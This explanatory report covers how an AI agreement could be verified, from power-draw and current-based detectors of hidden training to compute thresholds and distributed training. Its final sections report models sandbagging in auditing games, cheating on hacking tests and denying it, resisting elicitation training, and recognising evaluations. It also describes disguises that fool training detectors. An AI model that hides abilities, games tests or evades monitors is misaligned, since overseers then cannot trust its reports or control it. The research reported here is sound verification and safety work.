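A successful re-run shows that the chips did the declared work, but they may have done other work too. To rule that out, the verifier needs an independent estimate of all the work they did. The verifier could base this estimate on electricity use, because every operation uses some electricity and the verifier can install its own meter outside the chips.

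Some operations use much more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. Most of the variation came from the precision of the numbers. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

Suppose the operator declares D operations. The verifier knows that each costs between r_low and r_high, and that the energy the machine uses for everything else could vary by W. Since the verifier must accept any total that honest work could explain, hidden work can use as much as (r_high − r_low) × D + W without raising an alarm. If c is the least energy that a hidden operation can cost, then

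hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + W] / c.

More declared work makes undeclared work easier to hide but leaves the chip less time to do it, so the most can be hidden when the chip is partly busy with declared work. On the A100, the upper limit on hidden work was 1.16 times everything the chip could do in its declared number format, even though the verifier already knew the format. (The limit can exceed 1 because chips handle less precise numbers faster.) This limit assumes that every unknown favours the violator at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. A power meter alone therefore can't even confirm that a chip is half idle when it is supposed to be.

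Combining the meter with other checks greatly reduced the limit, to 0.059 under the study's strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work to find out how much energy it really needed. If the same fraction applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, as much as 5,900 chips' worth of work could go unnoticed. That is about 52 million chip-hours a year, enough for seven training runs at the EU threshold. The study assumed a perfect meter, and its laboratory readings came from the chip's own energy counter.

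### Recognising training by its rhythm

A data centre's power draw may indicate the kind of work its chips are doing better than the amount. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the power draw of the whole data centre rises and falls with this cycle, whereas chips that answer users' questions have no common rhythm. The size of the load is much less informative. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nothing about a load of that size identifies it from outside as AI.

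Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. They tested it on simulated power readings from a data centre that was supposed to be doing inference. When the meter took at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Run continuously, the program would raise about three false alarms a day.

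They also tried eight disguises. Only one worked, and in its strongest form it hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, even with a stricter alarm setting that would wrongly flag only one honest run in a thousand. In small training experiments, the same disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. The extra compute matters for deterrence because it makes cheating more expensive even when nobody notices it, and gives the operator more to hide from the other checks.

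These are promising figures for a cheap device, but they come from simulated data, in which the researchers chose how noisy inference would be. Nobody has yet repeated the test in a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

### Tests on real chips

Researchers have tested detectors on real chips, though only on a few at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other jobs. From five seconds of current, their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

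*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that recognises AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, so it costs nothing and needs no extra equipment. In about 1,400 runs across nine types of chip, the program recognised training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. The method works against a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, but an operator who owns the chips could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that prevents this, which does not yet exist in a form that rival states would trust.

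Both teams also disguised training as something else, and tested each disguise on a detector that had learned from the other disguises but not from that one. This test is realistic, because a violator would be unlikely to use a disguise that the verifier had already studied. Most disguises failed. Against the most effective, Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, and Rahman and Tajdari's to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the dip in power, which brought their rate back to at least 98 per cent. But they designed the rule after seeing which disguise had worked, so the result does not show how well the detector would catch a new one. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's study slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

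Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a detector that learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. A detector that has instead learned what training looks like may miss training that looks different. Scher and Thiergart had suggested Kimpson's approach, which suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run. A violator then has to make training closely imitate particular declared work, not just look unlike training.

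Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 GPU. The permitted work was processing prompts, generating answers and idling. The detector examined the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows did not resemble the permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained hidden training, under all five types of disguise. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts that counted towards the result, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

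This test came closer to a perfect score than any other, but it was fairly easy. The model had 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than a model with a trillion. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and they did not include the one that had worked best against earlier detectors. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is when a false alarm is least likely to matter. It spent less than half an hour answering prompts. No false alarms occurred in that time, but a test that short is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. On the detector's scale of unfamiliarity, permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, which slightly overlaps the range for training, 0.66 to 0.71.

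Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on the new recordings. One classified all the permitted reading of prompts as training. The other mostly avoided that mistake but missed all of the best-hidden training. An accuracy of 97 per cent in one laboratory is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on another chip with other software.

### When silence means nothing

Kimpson's detector depends on its reference, a two-part recording of permitted work. It learns what normal work looks like from one part and uses the other to set how unfamiliar an activity must be to raise an alarm. If a permitted activity is missing from both parts, the detector raises false alarms almost continuously whenever the chip does it. This is a nuisance, but the verifier at least knows that something is wrong.

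The opposite failure is more dangerous. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first part but kept it in the second, idleness scored as unusual but had to count as acceptable, so the alarm threshold rose. The detector then missed all 188 bursts of training. It also raised no false alarms, so from outside it looked better than the working version. An inspector could cause this failure by mistake, and an operator who managed to run some training during the recording could cause it on purpose.

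This is the study's most important result for a society that wants to prove absence. A monitor that has been silent for a year may have had nothing to report, or it may not work. The remedy, as suggested earlier, is to plant known violations and see whether the monitor reports them. When Kimpson tested the detectors on openly conducted training, the broken one flagged only 0.17 per cent of it, while the working one flagged 100 per cent. But the planted violations must resemble the hidden ones. When the second part of the reference contained a small amount of training, the detector still recognised nearly all the open training but missed the best-hidden kind.

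The reference recording also goes out of date. In a rough check that used a short recording of the chip generating answers on one day, 29 per cent of the same activity on other days looked suspicious. Inspectors would have to witness recordings being made over several days, and presumably again whenever the operator changed its software or models. A company that serves many models to millions of users would have far more to record than the three activities in the test.

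### From one chip to 100,000

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If the true rate for busy chips were 6.3 an hour, there would be 630,000. No inspectorate could investigate them one by one. An alarm also shows only that the work is unfamiliar. In the test, undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the detector in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions before anyone makes an accusation.

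The verifier could instead count how many chips are in alarm at once. If a false alarm lasts ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be giving one at any moment at the lower rate, and about 1,750 at the higher rate. A secret training run on 5,000 chips would stand out clearly against either number. Pooling the alarms in this way could let even a mediocre detector find a large run.

This works only if false alarms on different chips are independent, and they may well not be. A software update could make the normal work of every chip look unfamiliar at once. Pooling would also miss small violations, such as eight chips doing forbidden research or running a few copies of a stolen model, because their alarms would be lost among the false ones. None of the tests on real chips checked whether one model's inference can be told from another's, so a stolen model running in place of an approved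 one might not raise an alarm at all.

### People as detectors

The sensors record what chips do but not why, and staff may know both. Baker and colleagues propose confidential programmes that would let staff report violations to the verifier and reward them for doing so, within a narrow scope that protects other secrets. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. Better lie detectors might help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but they often cannot share their evidence. Staff reports, interviews and intelligence work could each reveal an undeclared data centre as well as the misuse of a declared one, which none of the devices can do.

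Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowing and interviews are likely to be effective and have strong precedents, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well either would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught.

The formula for random checks gives an idea of how the chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If 500 people know, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 99 per cent. If only 20 people know, it is 18 per cent. The estimate assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful in a state that can threaten all of them and their families. Legal protection is also of little use to people whose own government runs the project.

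A secret project will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing the AI systems themselves to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024, after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. The refusals would also have to withstand attempts to remove them by a developer who controls the training.

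## Estimates of how little hardware a powerful AI needs

Counting chips can show that nobody has built a powerful AI only if building one takes a lot of chips. A verifier can overlook a few hundred without much harm if a powerful AI takes ten thousand, but has to account for nearly every AI chip in the society if it takes thirty.

Engineers estimate the compute that goes into training with a short formula:

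training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in the model (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. For each token, the chips use each weight in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took

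6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A verifier can use such a figure to work out how long the training should have taken. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, which would need about 67 days at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each. If the chips had been busy for twice as long, the verifier would want to know what else they were used for.

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and N then counts only those. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the strongest model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Training it therefore takes about a quarter as much compute per token as training Llama 3.1-405B did, although Kimi has seven times as many weights.

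The usual estimate also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as writing code. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) describes how Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from its predecessor K3 without any new pretraining, by putting much more compute into the later stage. The score on one widely used index had risen from about 44 to about 55 by 99 days after K3 came out. A verifier who looked only at the number of weights and the amount of pretraining text would have given both models the same estimate.

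### Thresholds in law, and how they lose force

The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, starts at 10^26. A US executive order also used 10^26 from October 2023 to January 2025, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares these thresholds with a much stricter draft treaty, published by Scher and colleagues in 2025, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. In a year, about 7,900 H100s could reach California's threshold, 790 the EU's and 79 the level the treaty would ban.

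These numbers stay fixed while developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. Rahman uses a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years and 10^23 in about four, when eight H100s could do that much computation in a year. Each year, chips also provide about 1.37 times as much compute per dollar as the year before, so the two trends together would cut the cost tenfold in 1.6 years.

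The rate at which the compute requirement falls is very uncertain. Historical data are compatible with the requirement halving anywhere from every 2 months to every 22 months, so a tenfold fall could take between about seven months and six years.

Models already on the market show that training compute has become a less reliable guide to ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 148. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore catch GPT-4 but miss Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. Kimi K2.5's score is statistically indistinguishable from that of GPT-5, which scores 150 and used roughly eleven times as much compute. Grok 4 scores 147 and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to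 an Epoch AI estimate that the group labels speculative.

The threefold rate comes from data that end before the latest generation of models, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) proposed it as a shared yardstick for AI companies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

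Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the acceleration is not a measure of efficiency, and the threefold rate should not be multiplied by seven. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent pace is partly catching up and may not last. OpenAI's test set was also small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

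Loss can also fail to reflect progress. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 154. Most of that gain came from training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this later training. The new data are a good reason to review a compute threshold more often than every two years, but they don't give a new rate for lowering it.

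Small operators may benefit less than these figures suggest, because many improvements to training help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If most progress is of this kind, the compute needed for a given ability will fall more slowly as the amount needed gets smaller. The forecast of eight H100s in four years would then understate the hardware required, and the verifier's task would be easier than it implies. Nobody has published the data needed to determine the size of this effect.

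### Training on many small sites

Data centres at the scale of the leading companies are too large and use too much power to hide, but a training run that needs hundreds or thousands of chips may not need them all in one place. Newer training methods let groups of chips work mostly independently and exchange results less often, over ordinary internet connections. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the strictest limit anyone has proposed. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher, modelled the cost of training a large AI across sites that each stay below this limit.

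The model multiplies the number of operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor, because the copies of the AI trained at separate sites diverge between exchanges and some of the work is wasted. The result is the equivalent compute in a single data centre, which Rahman compares with the thresholds. Another factor allows for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller AI on more text than would be ideal.

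| Compute reached (FLOP) | Chips | Hardware cost | Ordinary training that gives an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | about 540 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

*Rahman's estimates for training on sites below the proposed registration limit. The cheapest way of reaching 10^24 slightly overshoots it.*

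According to the last column, a violator who spends $3.8 billion nominally breaks California's threshold but gets a model that a normal data centre could match with about a fifth of the compute. Going from the second row to the third multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the useful compute by only about three. Spreading out is therefore cheap for a moderately large model but very expensive for a leading one. Reaching 10^25 costs about three times as much as it would in one place, which a rich company or even a rich individual could afford.

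These costs assume a patient violator. When hardware, algorithms and budgets all improve, a very long training run makes no sense, because somebody who starts later with better equipment will finish first. Rahman puts the longest sensible run at

T = 1 / (h + s + m),

where h, s and m are the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, it rises to about two years, and Rahman's estimates use this figure. A treaty that works as intended therefore gives violators more time, so they need fewer chips at once. It also gives everyone else more time to notice them.

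The estimates go far beyond what anyone has done. The largest run of this type that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of the lowest threshold in the table, a twentieth of the EU's and about a two-hundredth of California's. Most of the efficiency factors come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights, with at most 16 copies training side by side. Rahman extrapolates to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. A more cautious value for one of these factors reduces the useful compute of the largest operations by about half. Rahman also assumes that the violator has enough good text and that every site finishes its share of the work on time.

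Some of the model's assumptions are probably too pessimistic. Covenant-72B did better than several of them predicted, and large companies such as Google are still improving the methods. Rahman is confident that this type of training can pass the existing thresholds, but much less confident about the exact figures above 10^26. That confidence seems fair for 10^24, which is only about twice what Covenant-72B used, but reaching 10^26 is still a forecast.

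Scher and Thiergart had already warned in 2024 that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They concluded that tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret sites. Rahman's figures support this, because a violator has to buy the chips wherever it puts them, and has to buy more if it spreads them out, since that wastes compute.

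| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

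*How effective Rahman expects each countermeasure to be.*

Rahman recommends the first four. Capping internet speeds would slow everyone's connection, and monitoring traffic would achieve little because each site exchanges no more data than an ordinary household might. Whistleblowing suits this threat well because people must install and maintain equipment at every site, and hundreds of sites need far more staff than one building.

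The memory rule is Rahman's addition to the draft treaty. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is below the limit. This would raise the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP by about half. The violator would also need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and somebody could discover or report any of them.

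No measure rates higher than "medium" against a state. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, so a verifier cannot put them into the formulas for deterrence or for the value of a clean pass. They support the claim that private groups would struggle to reach 10^26 unnoticed, but not the same claim about a government or about anyone who needs only 32 chips.

### Copies need no training

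A member who copies a finished model avoids all of these costs. Several companies publish the weights of their models, and the best of these "open-weight" models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

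The lag is longer for some dangerous abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind at cybersecurity tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger models they have not released. If so, the true gap is wider.

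If a society defines "powerful" by ability, the lag is how long it has before anyone can download a powerful model. Suppose it had drawn the line at the best public model's overall score on 1 September 2026. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and from that day anyone could download a model that met the definition. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. Someone with an average American home connection, at 310 million bits a second, could download a compressed version of Kimi in about ten hours. A verifier must either keep moving the line above the best open-weight model, and accept whatever that model can do, or search for copies.

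Theft removes even the lag of a few months, because a thief can take a model on the day its developer finishes it, before the public knows it exists. Scher and Thiergart list securing weights against theft among the tasks governments would have to start early. They suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre. This could protect future models, but not weights that are already public.

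### What one server can do

Running a model requires holding all of its weights in memory. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 GB. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the text the model is processing. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so it needs three such servers at one byte per weight, or two if the operator compresses each weight to half a byte. 问舟 points out that even the compressed version is far too large for a home computer.

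A small firm could easily afford this hardware, though. At the prices Rahman uses, a server with eight H100s costs about $330,000, and one with eight H200s would cost more. It draws about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Eight H200s are about as fast as eight H100s, at half the draft treaty's limit, and their 1,128 GB of memory is below Rahman's limit. Even the strictest proposed rules would therefore not require the owner to register this server. Rahman's memory rule would cover the two servers running compressed Kimi, which have 2,256 GB between them. A rule based on speed alone would not, because 16 H200s only just reach the limit.

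One server is far too slow to train a leading model. Its eight chips perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, so they would take a century to reach the EU's threshold and more than 370 years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1-405B. They could make smaller changes to an existing model. The draft treaty also bans further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10^23 FLOP, a limit the server would take about a year to reach.

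The server is far more useful for running a finished model. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier example of a data centre's traffic, one server produces 16,000. That is enough to run about 320 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each, much faster than people write. The actual number would probably be lower, because each copy needs its own working memory and 320 copies would have only 0.4 GB each. Even 30 copies working day and night could staff a small company or run many online accounts. A second server would be enough for much of the small-scale AI research described earlier.

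On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 chips could run about four million copies, 12,500 times as many, and could also train a successor. A verifier who has accounted for every large data centre can therefore rule out a hidden AI workforce of millions, but not an AI that runs one company from a small hidden machine.

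## Experiments on whether tests can reveal what a model can do

A verifier who had found every computer in the society would still need to find out what the models on them can do. The obvious method is to give each model tasks and count how many it completes. If a model breaks into a practice computer network, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools or too little time, the test may be faulty, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, but showing that no model is above the threshold for a powerful AI requires an upper bound.

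A developer's safeguards can also lower a score. When outside companies tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the safeguards sent about 8 per cent of one company's tasks to an older, weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another company found that Fable 5 refused almost every question on biology and cybersecurity, two subjects a verifier would particularly want to test. Someone who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards, so a verifier needs to test a version without them.

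Successes need checking too, because a model that gets the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown that it can do the task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on five leading models it had tested on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI used a monitoring program to look for cheating and warned that the program may have missed some.

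How much a failure should reassure the verifier depends on how likely an able model would have been to fail. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can do some dangerous task, and that the test brings the ability out nine times in ten. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that an able model would hide the ability from any test. An able model then fails 37 per cent of the time, and the verifier's remaining doubt after a failure rises to 8.5 per cent. If an able model would certainly hide the ability, the doubt stays at 20 per cent and the test was a waste of time.

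### The auditing games

Researchers have tried to measure how well testers can catch a model that hides an ability, which is called sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues (2024) with formally defining sandbagging in AI tests. Also in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues studied "password-locked" models, which researchers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets the researchers prove that the model has the ability.

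AISI used such models in a contest with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team of three or four people prepared five models, two that hid an ability and three that were honest. A second team of the same size, the auditors, had to find the two. To win, the auditors had to give each of those two at least a 90 per cent chance of hiding an ability, and each honest model no more than a 50 per cent chance.

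In a trial game, the first team made only a token effort. The auditors spent 40 person-hours, caught one of the two guilty models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest model.

The final game used five new models and was much harder. One guilty model, called Cedar, underperformed on many subjects. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking puzzles. The first team had also given several models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to make honest models look suspicious. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model out of five correctly. They were 93 per cent sure that Oak was guilty, but they were at least 91 per cent sure of the same thing about all three honest models. The only model they thought fit for release was Cedar. (The rules rewarded confidence of 90 per cent or more, so the auditors probably exaggerated.)

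The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. They caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but they also dropped their correct accusation against Oak. They were now right about two of the five models, and their false alarms had fallen from three to two. Declaring every model honest would have been right for three of the five.

The auditors caught one of the two guilty models in each stage of the final game. One in two is statistically compatible with a true detection probability anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors can't establish a detection rate. The games are more informative about why each method succeeded or failed.

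| Method | Where a model hid an ability | Where nothing was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's answers | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, moderate suspicion of Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Changing the instructions | Cedar improved less than some honest models, Oak by 8 points | Equal or larger improvements, even from irrelevant text |
| Measuring internal activity | Clear signal in Cedar, none in Oak | False alarms from harmless habits |
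| Adding random noise to the weights\* | Scores rose by about 9 per cent on average | Scores rose by about 4 per cent on average |
| Training on one solved example of the same task | Full recovery in Cedar, and in Oak\* | Sometimes a rise of 10 points or more |
| Training on a different task | Large gains in Cedar, none in Oak | A rise of 10 points in one honest model |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain |

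*How the main methods performed in the final auditing game. An asterisk marks results that the researchers obtained after the game, when they already knew which models were guilty.*

Reading the models' answers could miss deliberate underperformance and could also lead auditors to suspect honest models. Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a genuinely weaker model. An AI system that helped the auditors read transcripts suggested that an honest model, which had scored 49.9 per cent on a science test, had aimed for a score that was neither suspiciously low nor high. The auditors were also 95 per cent sure that another honest model was hiding something. It was a copy of a small model that they already knew to be honest, padded with extra layers that did nothing, and its apparent size led them to expect it to perform better.

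The auditors used probes to measure internal activity. They told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded the numbers inside it as it processed true and false statements, and worked out a simple statistical rule for telling the two cases apart. They then applied the rule while the model took its tests. The probe gave a strong and correct warning about Cedar on many tests, but the auditors did not act on it because they couldn't be sure what it was measuring.

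They checked the probes against known cases by asking each model to underperform and seeing whether the reading rose. Oak's probe failed this check, so they rightly ignored it. Testing against known cases would also have exposed the broken power monitor in Kimpson's tests. Probes may be hard to rely on more generally, since *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* cites research in which they varied from model to model and generalised poorly from one kind of deception to another.

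### What further training brings out

In the most successful method, the auditors took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a task, trained the suspect model on it many times, and measured whether its score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores always rose above the level that the password unlocked. When the researchers tried the method on Oak after the game, its score on the hacking puzzles rose by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the training may have taught Oak new skills as well as recovering hidden ones.

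This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a model was sandbagging, because models that aren't sandbagging also improve with training. It matters much less to a verifier who only wants to know whether a model is above a given level of ability. Anyone who has the weights can train the model in the same way, so it makes sense to count whatever the model can do after a little training as part of its ability. Taylor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend that, for now, developers use such training to remove any sandbagging.

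The training example must not give the answers away, though. Most of the models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after training on a single example. Their opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so they could win by repeating the game in that example.

Results like these are the best argument that tests still work, if the tester has the weights or can at least train the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that ordinary training on solved examples already brings out hidden abilities when the tester has such access. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that did as well without any training, by copying a small part of an honest model's internal activity into the suspect model while it ran. But this method requires an honest version of the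 suspect model, and nobody yet knows how to get one outside the laboratory. A tester who can only send questions is limited to the first two methods in the table, which did worst.

Training on solved examples requires somebody who can solve the task. Oak shows that an example from a different subject may not help, so a verifier needs an example for each ability it is worried about, and can't have one for an ability that nobody has thought of. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could write good enough examples for open-ended work such as research. The same problem would arise with any task beyond both human experts and trusted models.

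Testers can avoid this problem with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the training rewards the good ones, so testers only need to recognise a good answer. The leading developers already use this method to estimate dangerous abilities before they release a model. However, *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models built for the experiment resisted this training on biosecurity and AI research tasks, while doing as well as before on unrelated ones. When reinforcement learning fails to bring out an ability, that is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the model lacks it.

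### Abilities that researchers planted

In all these experiments, the researchers trained the models to hide their abilities, because otherwise nobody could have checked whether the auditors were right. Taylor and colleagues think that if a model came to sandbag for reasons of its own, the behavior could be harder to train away, because the model might adapt to the testers' efforts. Such a model could also be easier to catch, because unlike Cedar and Oak, which underperformed out of trained habit, it might have to work out when and how to fail, and could give itself away in the process. Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger.

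The planted models are a better guide to what a dishonest developer could do, since such a developer would also train the model directly. Even so, the games probably understate the danger, because the rules barred the first team from training its models to defeat probes. A real developer could do that and might also add an undetectable backdoor. Both guilty models also came from the same model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and the tests all had clear right answers.

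These experiments also cannot show how often models sandbag in practice. AISI's trends report of December 2025 drew on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. It found that models could sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that any had done so spontaneously, as the law firm CMS noted in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but the auditing games suggest that testers could easily have missed a model that sandbagged well.

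### Models that recognise a test

A model that hides an ability only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this inside six models. In every one, a probe given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt would pick out the test more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This doesn't prove that the models use the difference, since test questions may simply be written in a different style.

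Developers report on the same question in system cards, which describe their tests of new models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which the suspicion seemed to influence the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 43 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The 29, 43 and 96 per cent figures measure different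 things and cannot be compared with one another. Only the comparison among the four Claude models uses a single scale, and it shows a clear but moderate increase.

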